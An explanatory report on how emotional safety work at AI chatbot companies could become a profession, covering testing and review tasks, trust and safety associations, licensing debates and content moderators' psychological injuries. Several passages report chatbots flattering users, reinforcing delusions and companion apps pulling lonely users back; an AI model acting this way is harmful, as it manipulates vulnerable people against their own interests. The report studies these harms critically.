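# Professionalizing emotional safety work in companion and assistant AI companies

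## What emotional safety work is and when an occupation counts as a profession

Emotional safety work is paid work to prevent, detect and respond to emotional or psychological harm that an AI product may cause or worsen in its users. Psychologists, psychiatrists, policy writers, researchers, contract reviewers and outside advisers all do it. Some work on companion chatbots, which a company builds or a user adopts for a continuing social relationship. Others work on assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude that many people also turn to for emotional support. The work borrows from clinical psychology and from trust and safety, the work of writing and enforcing online companies' rules on harmful content and behaviour. Nobody needs a licence to do emotional safety work, and the people who do it differ widely in how much they can change the product.

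Four harms recur in the research and in the companies' own accounts: missed suicide risk, reinforced delusion, emotional reliance and sycophancy. In *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, the National Academy of Medicine's summary of a January 2026 panel, experts say chatbots do not consistently notice when a user is in crisis, although the panel thought ChatGPT and Gemini were good at directing people to help once they disclose distress. Chatbots reinforce delusion when they go along with a false belief and the user comes to hold it more firmly. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop between user and model. Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace a user's relationships, obligations or well-being. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the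 user's interests, and it contributes to both delusion and reliance. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a chatbot bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct 49% more often than human answers did. People also trusted the sycophantic models more and wanted to keep using them, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

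These conversations are a tiny share of the total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company warned that better methods could change these figures materially. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares have held, 0.15% is about 1.35 million people a week.

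### The tasks

Much of the work is deciding and writing down what a model should do when, for example, one user says that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, or another says that she prefers the chatbot to people. At OpenAI, staff put these decisions into "taxonomies", detailed guides that describe a type of sensitive conversation and set out good and bad responses to it. For the user who prefers the chatbot, the desired reply is warm, makes clear that the chatbot is there to add to what other people give, and asks what makes talking to people harder. OpenAI's job advertisement *Model Policy Manager* lists mental health among the areas covered by its Model Policy team, which writes taxonomies and the criteria for testing models against them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, advertises an equivalent job in *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being*, which involves drafting policies on mental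 health, sycophancy, delusions and emotional attachment. The company prefers an advanced degree in a clinical field but will accept a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience.

Testing comes next, and this is where clinicians are most visible. Staff assemble hard conversations, let the model answer, and grade the answers against the taxonomy. In 2025, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers, rating the safety of the models' actual answers or advising on the approach. When they graded the same answers, they agreed 71–77% of the time, which is respectable for clinical judgement but means they disagreed about what counts as a good reply in roughly a quarter of cases. Much of the grading is automated. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes a sycophancy test in which one Claude model plays out a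 worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test, a second model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades.

Reviewing flagged conversations is closer to traditional content moderation. A classifier, a small model that scans chats for signs of danger, picks out the conversations, and staff must decide how sensitive to make it. Suppose that 70 of 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI's rate), and that the classifier catches nine in ten of them but wrongly flags one in a hundred of everyone else. It will flag 63 people who may be in trouble and about 1,000 who are not. A stricter setting would reduce the false flags but miss more of the 70. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, User Well-being* includes setting that threshold and running the review queues among the duties. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being* describes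 a manager above the analysts who trains and checks the "review partners" who read the material, a phrase that suggests outside contractors. Some reviews lead directly to action. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative for ChatGPT to alert if the user seems at serious risk of self-harm. A small team of trained people reviews each case before any alert goes out, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

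Crisis referral means deciding when to show a user a helpline, which helpline to show, and how to word the message. Product staff and lawyers share this task with outside specialists. Anthropic takes the helplines in its crisis banner from ThroughLine, a company that keeps a verified list of services in more than 170 countries. Anthropic has also asked the International Association for Suicide Prevention to gather advice from clinicians, researchers and people who have had suicidal thoughts.

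The study of emotional reliance is the least settled of the tasks, and researchers do most of it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes a survey by Zhang and colleagues that found light to moderate dependence in 76% of 1,000 chatbot users. OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment was 0.15%. The two teams studied different people and used different thresholds, and there is no accepted standard for judging which threshold is better. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the National Academy of Medicine panel, complained that researchers across the field have neither a list of the harms nor methods to measure them. Anthropic has offered to fund independent researchers to build public tests of how models affect well-being, and concedes that the industry is still working towards clear standards.

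Finally, some of these people advise on launches. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models, so the results are now available before a release, but this doesn't settle what anyone must do about a bad result. The company's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a panel of outside advisers, counsels it on its broader approach, while clinicians from its physician network help shape and test the model's behaviour. Anthropic's job advertisement for a policy manager includes advising on safety interventions among the duties, but no power to stop a release. This is only weak evidence that the manager lacks that power, since job advertisements seldom specify who can overrule whom.

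All of these tasks are harder at a companion app. Replika and Character.AI offer personas for friendship or romance, often with an avatar that the user designs, and some such apps send messages first to draw the user back. People spend nearly four times as long with AI companions as with other chatbots, according to *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review. A proposal to discourage attachment conflicts with what customers pay for at a companion company, whereas at an assistant company it would change a minor part of a product that people mostly use for other things. The two kinds of product overlap, however, and California's legal definition of a companion chatbot can include general assistants.

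### What sociologists ask of a profession

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964), the sociologist Harold Wilensky objected to calling any skilled, salaried job a profession. He traced the history of eighteen occupations and found that most of the established professions had developed in the same way. People began doing the work full time, then set up schools to teach it, formed an association, won legal protection for the work and adopted a code of ethics. He saw two essentials underlying these steps: autonomous expertise and a "service ideal", the norm that the client's interest comes before the practitioner's profit. In *Fighting the Enemy Within?*, Trappenburg and Noordegraaf explain how the two fit together. If only doctors can judge other doctors' competence, and the public trusts them to judge with patients in mind, then the public has grounds to let doctors govern themselves.

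This work provides a usable checklist for a profession: a body of knowledge, required training, a licence or other control over who may enter, an ethical code, an association, and a claim to the work that others recognise. Emotional safety work has fragments of a body of knowledge, but no required training or control of entry of its own. Trust and safety, its nearest relative, does have an association. It arguably still falls short of the full checklist, as Shulruff and Menking (2026) acknowledge in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*.

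The item on knowledge is hard to satisfy because the knowledge can be neither too general nor too narrow. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Wilensky (1980) called this the best idea in his earlier paper and complained that readers had neglected it. Knowledge that is too general gives an occupation no exclusive claim because laymen already have it, and knowledge that is too narrow gives none because someone can easily program it. The claim is secure when the knowledge lies between the two, combining book learning with a feel for cases that people acquire only under supervision. Emotional safety work is vulnerable on both counts, since anyone could give the advice "be kind and mention a helpline", and the taxonomies and automated graders are meant to let a machine apply a clinician's judgement without her. The disagreement among OpenAI's clinicians suggests that some judgement is hard to codify,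 but it also makes it harder for the experts to tell an engineer that theirs is the right answer.

Andrew Abbott focused on how professions compete for work rather than on a checklist of traits. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, a 1986 paper on American and English lawyers, he argued that control of work is central to a profession's development and that competition with other professions for that work decides its history. He extended the argument in his 1988 book *The System of Professions*, in which professions compete for jurisdiction over "solvable problems", according to a review with the same title. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), a commentary on the book, identifies abstract knowledge as the main qualification for competing. On this view, several occupations could claim the work of responding to a distressed ChatGPT user. A psychologist sees a symptom, an engineer a misclassified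 message, a lawyer a liability, and a trust and safety manager a gap in the policy. Whoever gets colleagues to accept their description of the problem will tend to get the work. The American Psychological Association, which represents an established profession, has already become a partner of OpenAI.

Wilensky also noticed that rising occupations pass their unpleasant tasks to lower-status workers. Doctors, for example, pass them to nurses, who pass them to aides. Trappenburg and Noordegraaf call this "sloughing off". If AI companies follow the pattern, the people who read the most distressing conversations will have the least say in the rules. But Anthropic expects its analysts to report policy gaps they find in real cases, which partly remedies this.

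Licences, certification and association membership are easy to confuse. A licence is legal permission to practise an occupation, and a public board can withdraw it. A doctor who loses hers must stop treating patients. Certification is an organisation's statement that a person has met its standard, but it gives no legal monopoly on the work. A gym may prefer a certified personal trainer, but it can usually hire an uncertified one legally. Membership of an association may show only that someone paid the fee, as a keen photographer might to join a photographic society. A psychologist at an AI company may hold a licence to treat patients, but her employer could replace her with someone unlicensed.

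### Cosmetic roles and effective ones

Even a full set of credentials would not determine what happens when the expert and the company disagree. Wilensky suggested, based on data from 490 professors, lawyers and engineers, that bureaucracy "may enfeeble the service ideal more than it threatens autonomy". An employer can let its experts work as they think best and still gradually change the purposes they work for.

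The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained how organisations create posts that change little. She studied how American employers responded to the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which forbade discrimination but did not specify what compliance required. Employers created visible signs of compliance, including equal-opportunity offices, written policies and internal grievance procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures. Only some of these changed who was hired and promoted. In her account, courts came to accept their existence as evidence of fair treatment, often without examining closely whether they worked.

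A cosmetic role is the equivalent in a single job, a position that signals concern for safety but gives its holder no means of changing what the company does. A role can be cosmetic even if the executives who created it are sincere and the person in it is very good. AI companies work under pressures like those Edelman described, with loose standards and scrutiny from courts. OpenAI's February 2026 update described its work with its expert council and physician network, then reported that a California court had coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT. A company would publish such an update whether or not its advisers had real influence, so an outsider has to look for the means of influence. Four matter most.

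Access to evidence comes first because an adviser who sees only an average can miss failures and have no reason to object. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages that showed clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in 56% of scenarios that involved longer conversations on the same subjects.

Authority over decisions matters because companies weigh safety findings against launch dates and, in the case of sycophancy, against a feature that users like. The strongest form is launch-blocking authority, the power to stop or delay a release until the company resolves a safety concern. A right to a written answer from a named executive is weaker but still useful.

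A specialist needs protection from retaliation to use this authority. If the company can dismiss, sideline or refuse to promote her for saying no, she will save her objections for the worst cases, and she may misjudge which those are.

The last condition is that someone outside the company checks the work. OpenAI reported that a new model fell short of desired behaviour 65–80% less often, measured against its own taxonomies. The improvement may well be real, since clinicians who compared old and new answers also saw one. But a company that defines the harm, writes the test and publishes the score can make a weak role look strong, and even honest staff can grow used to a low standard.

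None of the four makes up for the absence of another. For example, a psychologist at a companion app might have the power to block any update, a contract that bars the company from punishing her for refusing, and an outside auditor who compares her decisions with the test results in her file each year. But if the legal department keeps real conversations from her, and her file holds only scores for single messages about suicide and self-harm, she could approve an update that makes the companion plead with users who try to say goodnight. The scores wouldn't change, and the auditor would find that her decision matched the file.

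## How trust and safety staff built a professional association

Trust and safety staff worked for almost two decades without an association. Evans (2025), in *Advancing Trust & Safety*, traces the term "trust and safety" to eBay, where Rob Chesnut, Jeff Taylor and Lisa Laursen coined it for their department in 2002. Other companies had similar teams, often under other names, and said little about them. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, give several reasons for the secrecy. Angry users threatened and stalked staff, spammers and abusers could learn to evade rules that companies explained, and discussing a case might expose the user involved. Companies also worried that sharing information with competitors might count as improper coordination. So people learned the job from colleagues, or over coffee with someone who did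 it elsewhere. In Wilensky's account of how an occupation becomes a profession, they had taken the first step, working full-time, but few of the later ones.

### A bill in Congress and a conference in California

In spring 2017 Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, read a draft bill by Representative Ann Wagner. The bill eventually became FOSTA, a 2018 law that narrowed Section 230, the 1996 statute that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. FOSTA made sites more liable for sex trafficking and prostitution that users arrange on them. In *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)*, Goldman recalls that the draft stunned him because the people who wrote it clearly did not know how internet companies moderated content. He wanted the companies to explain this themselves, on the record and with figures. After ten months and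 more than a hundred phone calls, he had a dozen of them present at a conference in Santa Clara in February 2018. More than 200 people attended, and by February 2019 there had been follow-up conferences in Washington, New York and Brussels.

Goldman had wanted to inform lawmakers, but he noticed how much the attendees enjoyed meeting each other. An existing professional association, which he does not name, also saw the opportunity and hired him to analyse the market. After hearing his findings in June 2018, it decided not to act for the time being. If its board had decided to act, trust and safety might have become a branch of an older occupation and perhaps adopted that occupation's standards.

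Goldman then teamed up with Clara Tsao, who had worked on content moderation in government, and Adelin Cai, who had spoken for Pinterest at the first conference. Tsao incorporated the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) in November 2019. It launched in June 2020 with a sister organisation for research and public education, now called the Trust and Safety Foundation.

### What TSPA may do and what it does

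TSPA is exempt from US income tax under section 501(c)(6), which covers business leagues, chambers of commerce and similar bodies. It must serve the shared interests of a line of work and cannot distribute profits to its members. It may lobby far more freely than a charity can, and it may write a code of ethics, certify people and expel members. The American Medical Association has the same tax status and lobbies a great deal.

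*New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety*, TSPA's launch statement by Cai, Macgillivray and colleagues, ruled out lobbying and said that neither TSPA nor the organisation launched with it would advocate policy positions for its corporate supporters or for anyone else. This keeps companies from using the association to promote their own positions, but it also leaves staff without a public advocate when, for example, a company cuts its safety team.

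TSPA membership is open to individual practitioners, students who hope to become practitioners, former practitioners looking for work, and people in universities and non-profit groups whose work concerns the field. Companies cannot join, but they can fund the association. The twelve founding supporters included Facebook, Google, Twitter, Airbnb and Match Group, which owns Tinder. The foundation, which is now a charity in its own right, started with $2 million from Cognizant, an outsourcing company that had supplied Facebook with content moderators. Today a company can become a "corporate supporter" and give its safety team membership as a benefit, or sponsor an event. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, was the "Visionary Sponsor" of the association's 2025 conference, and its chief of safety gave a keynote, according to TSPA's *TrustCon 2025* (2025). Evans asks membership bodies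 to consider whether their funding limits their freedom to act for their members. That is a fair question for TSPA because its supporters employ so many of its members, although sponsorship doesn't prove that Roblox had any say over the conference programme.

TSPA mostly helps its members do their jobs and find new ones. Volunteers wrote a curriculum that sets out the field's core concepts and standard practices. Members also get a job board, a library, a Slack workspace and mentoring, which TSPA's *What We Do* presents as a substitute for the career path that small companies seldom provide. The annual conference, TrustCon, drew more than 1,350 people from nearly 450 companies in July 2026. TSPA's *Past Events* lists crisis simulations, roundtables on how to measure moderators' well-being, and an October 2026 workshop on the return on investment from trust and safety. Workshop participants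 practiced making the case for their work by playing the sales, legal, product and policy departments of an imaginary social media company and working out how an underfunded safety team would hurt each department's goals.

The association has also begun to survey its members' conditions. TSPA's *2024 T&S Professionals Global Compensation Report*, published in 2025, covers salaries, benefits and working conditions and draws on more than 500 people in over 30 countries. Only one in three had benefits specific to the risks of the work. According to Zevo Health's *TrustCon Takeaways* (2025), a summary from a company that sells mental health support, respondents asked for such support more than any other benefit, and employers provided it inconsistently. The figures are rough because respondents chose to take part and make up about half a percent of the worldwide workforce, which TSPA's *About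 Us* puts at more than 100,000. Low-paid moderators at contractors are probably the least likely to hear of such a survey, so the true share with risk-specific benefits could well be lower.

The report is meant to help people negotiate their salaries, and it is the closest TSPA comes to bargaining for them. TSPA's *2026 Global Compensation Survey for T&S Professionals* (2026), the questionnaire for a second round, warns employers not to use the results to coordinate pay, which could break antitrust law. That round closed in September 2026, and TSPA hopes to share the findings in 2027.

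Privacy professionals have a much more established association, the IAPP. It has surveyed salaries since 2003, and more than 1,600 people answered its latest survey, according to its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025). Unlike TSPA, which has no comparable credential, the IAPP also awards professional certifications, and its survey helps members judge what those are worth.

### The companies' own body and the 2025 standard

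In February 2021, eight months after TSPA's launch, technology companies started their own body, the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP). Tews (2026) interviewed two of its leaders for *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, and one described it as an industry consortium that consults civil society but does not include it. Its member companies share five commitments: to consider safety while developing a product, set clear rules, enforce them effectively and proportionately, improve over time, and be transparent. DTSP lists about 35 examples of good practice under these commitments, and a company may substitute others.

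One of the partnership's first projects was a glossary, intended partly to "aid the professionalization of the field" and to help new staff learn. Alex Feerst, a former practitioner, edited it, and the member companies reviewed the definitions before and after a public consultation. The editors cut some terms that belonged to other occupations. They removed "data protection" because the IAPP already defined it in the glossary for its certifications. This is a small example of what Abbott described, in which a new occupation avoids claiming work that an older one already controls.

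CELE, an Argentine academic centre that studies freedom of expression, raised a more basic objection. It argued that trust and safety is a way of grouping certain practices inside private companies, and that calling it a discipline would wrongly suggest broad agreement on which problems matter. Badiei and colleagues replied that they were describing how practitioners use words and took no position on whether the field is an academic discipline. But they accepted that many of its concerns lack broad consensus, particularly across countries. A shared vocabulary is therefore weaker evidence of a profession than it looks, since two people can agree on what "harassment" means and still disagree about what to do with a given post.

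The partnership's framework became an international standard in June 2025, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025). DTSP wrote the text, and a joint committee of the two standards organisations adopted it. ISO/IEC provides it free of charge. Besides the commitments, it describes how a company can assess itself. The company first chooses one of three levels of assessment based on its size and the product's impact, then adjusts the level for other business factors, so a small discussion forum need not go through the same assessment as a global social network. The assessors gather information, identify what the company does to manage its risks, judge those practices, test them and write a report.

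The standard is useful to a safety manager who wants to show a sceptical boss what other companies do, but much less useful to an outsider. It consists of recommendations for a company's internal use, and public reporting is outside its scope. It also isn't a management system standard, the type auditors commonly use to certify companies in fields such as information security. A company could follow the whole procedure, discover that its moderators ignore half of all reports about self-harm, and tell nobody. According to the introduction, the standard is flexible because services differ and rigid rules are likely to be too broad or too narrow. This is a reasonable argument against prescribing the same practice everywhere, but it doesn't explain why the results should stay private.

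### A body of individuals and a body of companies

TSPA and DTSP are easy to confuse, and many of the same people and companies take part in both, but individual staff join TSPA while companies join DTSP. If a company wanted to halve its safety team, TSPA could help its members on the team find new jobs. DTSP could advise the company on good practice if it were a member, but neither body exists to take up the employees' case.

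A third model is the Integrity Institute, a think tank whose members are individuals who do trust and safety work, often called "integrity work". It shares their expertise with lawmakers independently of their employers. Evans quotes Sahar Massachi, one of its founders: "We don't just need to be hired, we need to be powerful." Before the US Senate questioned technology chief executives about child safety in January 2024, the institute's members and fellows prepared briefings for Senate staff and suggested questions for senators. The institute has also advised officials in Europe on the Digital Services Act and in Britain on the Online Safety Act.

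The institute also comes closest to having a code of ethics. Under the Integrity Institute's *Code of Conduct*, members accept an "Integrity Oath" that covers their professional behaviour both inside and outside the institute. The detailed rules, however, are about conduct in its online spaces and meetings, and one requires members to honour their non-disclosure agreements. That rule is hard to avoid, because members who leaked would risk losing their jobs, but it prevents a member who sees alarming test results at work from taking them to the institute. She can offer senators her general expertise, but not the internal evidence they would most like to see.

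After TrustCon in 2025, a writer for the newsletter Platformer asked why, as far as he could tell, no leader in trust and safety had resigned and spoken out over companies' reversals on hate speech and misinformation. He argued that this silence looked like surrender to outsiders. Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025) reports that the piece drew dozens of messages, which complicated his view. Speaking out carries legal, financial and professional risks, and none of the three bodies is set up to take on those risks for a member.

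### The argument over a licence

Of the items on the sociologists' checklist, trust and safety has an association, a journal at Stanford, university courses and a shared vocabulary. It has no required training, no licence and no disciplinary body that could stop someone from practising. Its body of knowledge is also thinner than the journal and courses suggest. Knittel and Menking's 2024 review, *Bridging Theory & Practice*, covered 75 scholarly works on online harassment and cyberbullying. None had analysed posts that moderators had removed or altered, and the people who designed new detection tools had not consulted practitioners. The most useful knowledge remains inside companies, and the Atlantic Council's *Current state of trust and safety* describes the same problem with best practices and tools.

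Evans, a lawyer who has worked for TikTok and for Britain's film classification body, makes the fullest case for binding standards. A company hires trust and safety staff to protect users, but they must also serve the company's interests, as its chief executive and board define them, and some own shares in it. Accountants face a similar conflict when they audit the companies that pay them, and they have a professional code to deal with it. Evans proposes a code that puts the interests of users and society first, backed by power to delay, halt or withdraw a product and by a written record whenever executives reject safety advice. Such a code would restrict staff but also give them grounds to refuse an instruction. She thinks codes work best when breaking them has consequences, up to losing the right to practise.

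The penalty matters because an employer can otherwise get around a refusal. Suppose a policy manager cites a voluntary code and refuses to approve a feature that makes a chatbot beg lonely users to stay. Her company can give the decision to a colleague who never signed the code. If the law reserved the decision for licensed people, the replacement would owe users the same duty and would also risk losing their licence. Licensing alone would not be enough, because the company could abolish the approval step.

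The first practical objection is that practitioners come from many fields. Of 27 practitioners who told Shulruff and Menking what they had studied, eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science and four law. Evans herself counts this variety as a strength. A single examination is unlikely to suit a fraud investigator, an engineer who builds classifiers and a specialist in eating disorders, and requiring a particular degree would exclude many people who are good at the work. The work also changes quickly. A syllabus from 2020 would probably have covered election interference and spam at length, but would have included little about chatbots that agree with users' delusions.

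Licensing could also give the state power over speech. Moderators decide which political claims, insults and images stay online, so a government that controlled the licensing board could punish those who removed its supporters' posts or left its critics' posts up. The lack of consensus that CELE points out makes this danger worse, because a board with no agreed standard of good moderation would have wide discretion. Safer platforms would not justify giving a government power over the people who moderate speech about it.

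Trust and safety staff work on every continent, but the existing courses are mostly in the United States and none is compulsory. A licence that required fees and an examination, probably in English, would be hardest on moderators in poorer countries, who already have the least bargaining power. It could push them out of the work without making their former employers more careful.

These objections are strong against licensing all 100,000 people. They are weaker against a binding code, or against licensing only the few senior people who approve products. The worry about speech is also weaker for emotional safety work, since hardly anyone would defend a chatbot's encouragement of suicide as a political opinion. But clinical judgement in that work would be hard to police. OpenAI's own clinicians could not always agree on a good reply, so a disciplinary board would have to rule only on clear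 failures.

### Chatbots and emotional harm since 2025

The three bodies have done little about emotional harm from chatbots. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (August 2025) urged companies that deploy chatbots to join the collaborations that trust and safety teams had already built. Speakers from Anthropic, Google and Character.AI later joined a panel at TrustCon 2026 on detecting and responding to mental health risk in conversations with AI, according to ThroughLine's *TrustCon 2026, San Francisco, July 20 to 22* (2026). The head of clinical work at ThroughLine, the helpline company that Anthropic uses, chaired the panel and gave a separate talk on complying with rules about suicide detection.

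Magid's *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that a speaker at another session cited research that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. Magid also heard Del Harvey, the chair of TSPA, who built Twitter's trust and safety organisation, argue that AI safety is the next stage of trust and safety and not a new discipline. In Abbott's terms, she was claiming the work for her own occupation. Many sessions were closed to the press, so practitioners may have shared more than outsiders know. Still, what speakers say on a conference panel doesn't bind anyone. Apart from TrustCon itself, none of the events that TSPA listed between February and October 2026 mentioned companion chatbots in its title or description. Child safety, by comparison, has its own track at TrustCon, which the Tech Coalition's *Building child safety capacity, together* (2026) says the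 coalition has sponsored for five consecutive years.

On the company side, DTSP's leaders described to Tews in April 2026 their guidance on age checks, the use of AI in content moderation, and settling disputes under European law, but did not mention companion chatbots. Other industry groups have come closer to addressing them. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Companion Tech Governance* (2026), a May presentation whose speakers included an American Psychological Association official, listed unhealthy emotional attachment among the risks of AI chatbots. In June, OpenAI joined the Family Online Safety Institute (2026), which also has company members.

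The 2025 standard could in principle cover a chatbot, since it applies to any public-facing digital service that manages risks from content and conduct. But it focuses on misbehaviour by users, defining abuse as use of a product that violates the provider's own rules, generally because that use makes harm more likely. This definition misses a man who talks to a companion app until four every morning and stops answering his sister's calls, because he has broken no rule and the messages that keep him there come from the product.

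## Psychological injury among content moderators and AI data workers

Someone would have to read that man's conversations to find out what was happening to him. Content moderators do similar work when they look at the posts and videos that users report, and it can injure them. Most of the evidence is about social media moderators, many of whom work for contractors. This evidence matters for emotional safety work because AI companies now give distressing material to their own reviewers, testers and data workers.

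### Five terms for the damage

People often use the names for these injuries interchangeably. Shulruff and Menking distinguish the injuries using definitions from earlier research, and the differences affect who can get treatment and compensation.

Post-traumatic stress is a natural and often temporary reaction to trauma. The effects last longer in post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), the only one of the five conditions here that is a psychiatric diagnosis. A person can develop PTSD without having been present at the event. Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, exposure to trauma through electronic media can count if viewing the material is part of the person's job. A moderator who watches videos of killings at work can therefore meet the definition, while someone who looks up the same videos out of curiosity generally can't.

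Secondary traumatic stress has symptoms similar to those of PTSD but comes from empathy with another person who went through the trauma. Vicarious trauma is a gradual change in a person's beliefs about safety, trust and control after long work with traumatised people. If a moderator who reviews videos of child abuse has nightmares about one of the children, that suggests secondary traumatic stress. If after two years she sleeps soundly but won't leave her son with any male relative, that looks more like vicarious trauma, though she may well consider her caution common sense.

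Burnout combines emotional exhaustion, detachment from other people and a feeling of achieving little. It can result from exposure to trauma or from a badly run workplace. A moderator who sees only spam can burn out, but is unlikely to develop trauma symptoms such as nightmares. Compassion fatigue is the combination of burnout and secondary trauma.

One person can have several of these conditions, and some symptoms look like ways of coping. Emotional detachment may help a moderator get through a shift, then turn into numbness that persists at home. Numbness probably makes moderators worse at the work too. Shulruff and Menking discuss the philosopher Pinchevski, who argues that companies pay moderators for their capacity to be traumatised, so long as the trauma stays too mild to interfere with the job. On this view, a moderator whom nothing disturbs would be a poor judge of what disturbs other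 people. Shulruff and Menking think such accounts portray moderators too readily as victims, when many chose the work to protect people.

### The settlement with Facebook

Selena Scola moderated Facebook posts for a contractor, Pro Unlimited, for nine months. In September 2018 she sued Facebook and Pro Unlimited in California, alleging that they had failed to provide a safe workplace and that thousands of violent images and videos had given her PTSD. Her lawyers wrote that touching a computer mouse, entering a cold building or hearing a loud noise could set off her symptoms, according to the public radio station APR (2020).

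Facebook's 7,500 moderators at the time reportedly reviewed about 10 million potentially rule-breaking posts a week (Tubefilter, 2020). That is more than 1,300 posts each, or about one every two minutes in a 40-hour week. Most were probably not violent, but a moderator couldn't know which ones were violent before opening them.

Scola originally wanted Facebook to set up a fund for testing and treating moderators. Other moderators joined her, and in May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million. The settlement covered 11,250 people who had moderated for Facebook's contractors in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida since 2015. The court gave final approval in July 2021.

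Each of them was due at least $1,000, which they could spend on a diagnostic screening or anything else. Anyone who wanted more had to send in a doctor's diagnosis. Gizmodo reported that a diagnosis of PTSD or a related condition would bring up to $1,500 more. Larger awards depended on the treatment a person was likely to need, and Top Class Actions, a website that follows such cases, gives the maximum as $50,000.

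The minimum payments of $1,000 each come to $11.25 million, which leaves at most $40.75 million for everything else. Law & Crime reported that the moderators' lawyers expected about half the group to qualify for more than the minimum. If that half had shared the remainder equally, each person would have received about $7,200 on top of the $1,000, so very few people could have received close to $50,000. For a moderator who earned $28,800 a year, as some did, the minimum was less than two weeks' pay.

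Tying the larger payments to a diagnosis reserved them for people who were ill, but it also made the amount a person received depend on which of the five terms applied to them. The mother who no longer trusts her male relatives may be changed for life, but she gets $1,000 unless a doctor also diagnoses PTSD, depression or a similar condition.

Facebook also agreed to give moderators at its American contractors mental health support and counselling, as Ajel reported, including regular sessions with licensed counsellors. They would also get tools that blur images, remove colour and mute sound. A lawyer for the moderators called it "an unprecedented program", and it was better than what most contractors had offered. The measures address the images and their after-effects but do little about pay or quotas. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether moderation had made anyone ill.

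### The Kenyan cases

Moderators in Nairobi did similar work for Facebook on much lower pay. They worked for Sama, a San Francisco company that supplied most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Some earned $414 a month for watching horrific content eight hours a day, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. In court papers, the moderators said they earned about $2.20 an hour and that moderators in richer countries earned $18 to $20.

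Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated content for Sama, sued Sama and Meta, Facebook's owner, in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and poor mental health support. According to a short history of the Kenyan cases by Nothias, a researcher at New York University, the companies' lawyers asked for an order to stop Motaung talking to the press. In January 2023 Meta decided to close Sama's moderation hub. More than 200 people lost their jobs, and many were left without work permits. Two months later 183 moderators sued for unfair dismissal. They also alleged that Meta had told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them.

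Meta replied that no Kenyan court could try it because it wasn't based in Kenya and didn't employ the moderators. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya disagreed and held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they worked in Facebook's own software. *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) is a partisan account by Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the moderators. It reports that, in the interim order, the judge called the work "inherently hazardous" and wanted the moderators to receive proper medical care "in place of wellness counselling".

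After the order, the parties tried mediation under a former chief justice, but it failed that October. In December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go ahead in Kenya.

The medical evidence comes from Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who examined 140 of the moderators about a year after they stopped moderating. Many still showed signs of PTSD and major depression, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. A news digest, *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, reports that 81%, or about 113 people, had severe PTSD symptoms, but it also describes all 140 as having severe PTSD.

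The lower figure is still extremely high, but it comes from people who were suing, and people who feel badly hurt are more likely to sue. They had also lost their income, and some had lost the right to work in the country, which could make almost anyone depressed. Without a comparison group or examinations from before they took the job, the diagnoses can't separate the effect of the videos from the effect of the dismissal. They are much better evidence that these people needed treatment than of how often moderation causes PTSD.

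By 2026 the court had joined Motaung's case to the other moderators', bringing the number of claimants to 187. On 22 April it ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama and the occupational safety authorities to be cross-examined on their written statements, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). The moderators say the Meta director's statement was misleading about the company's part in hiring and dismissing them. The court also refused to dismiss Motaung's amended claim. Almost four years after Motaung first sued, the main hearing still had no date.

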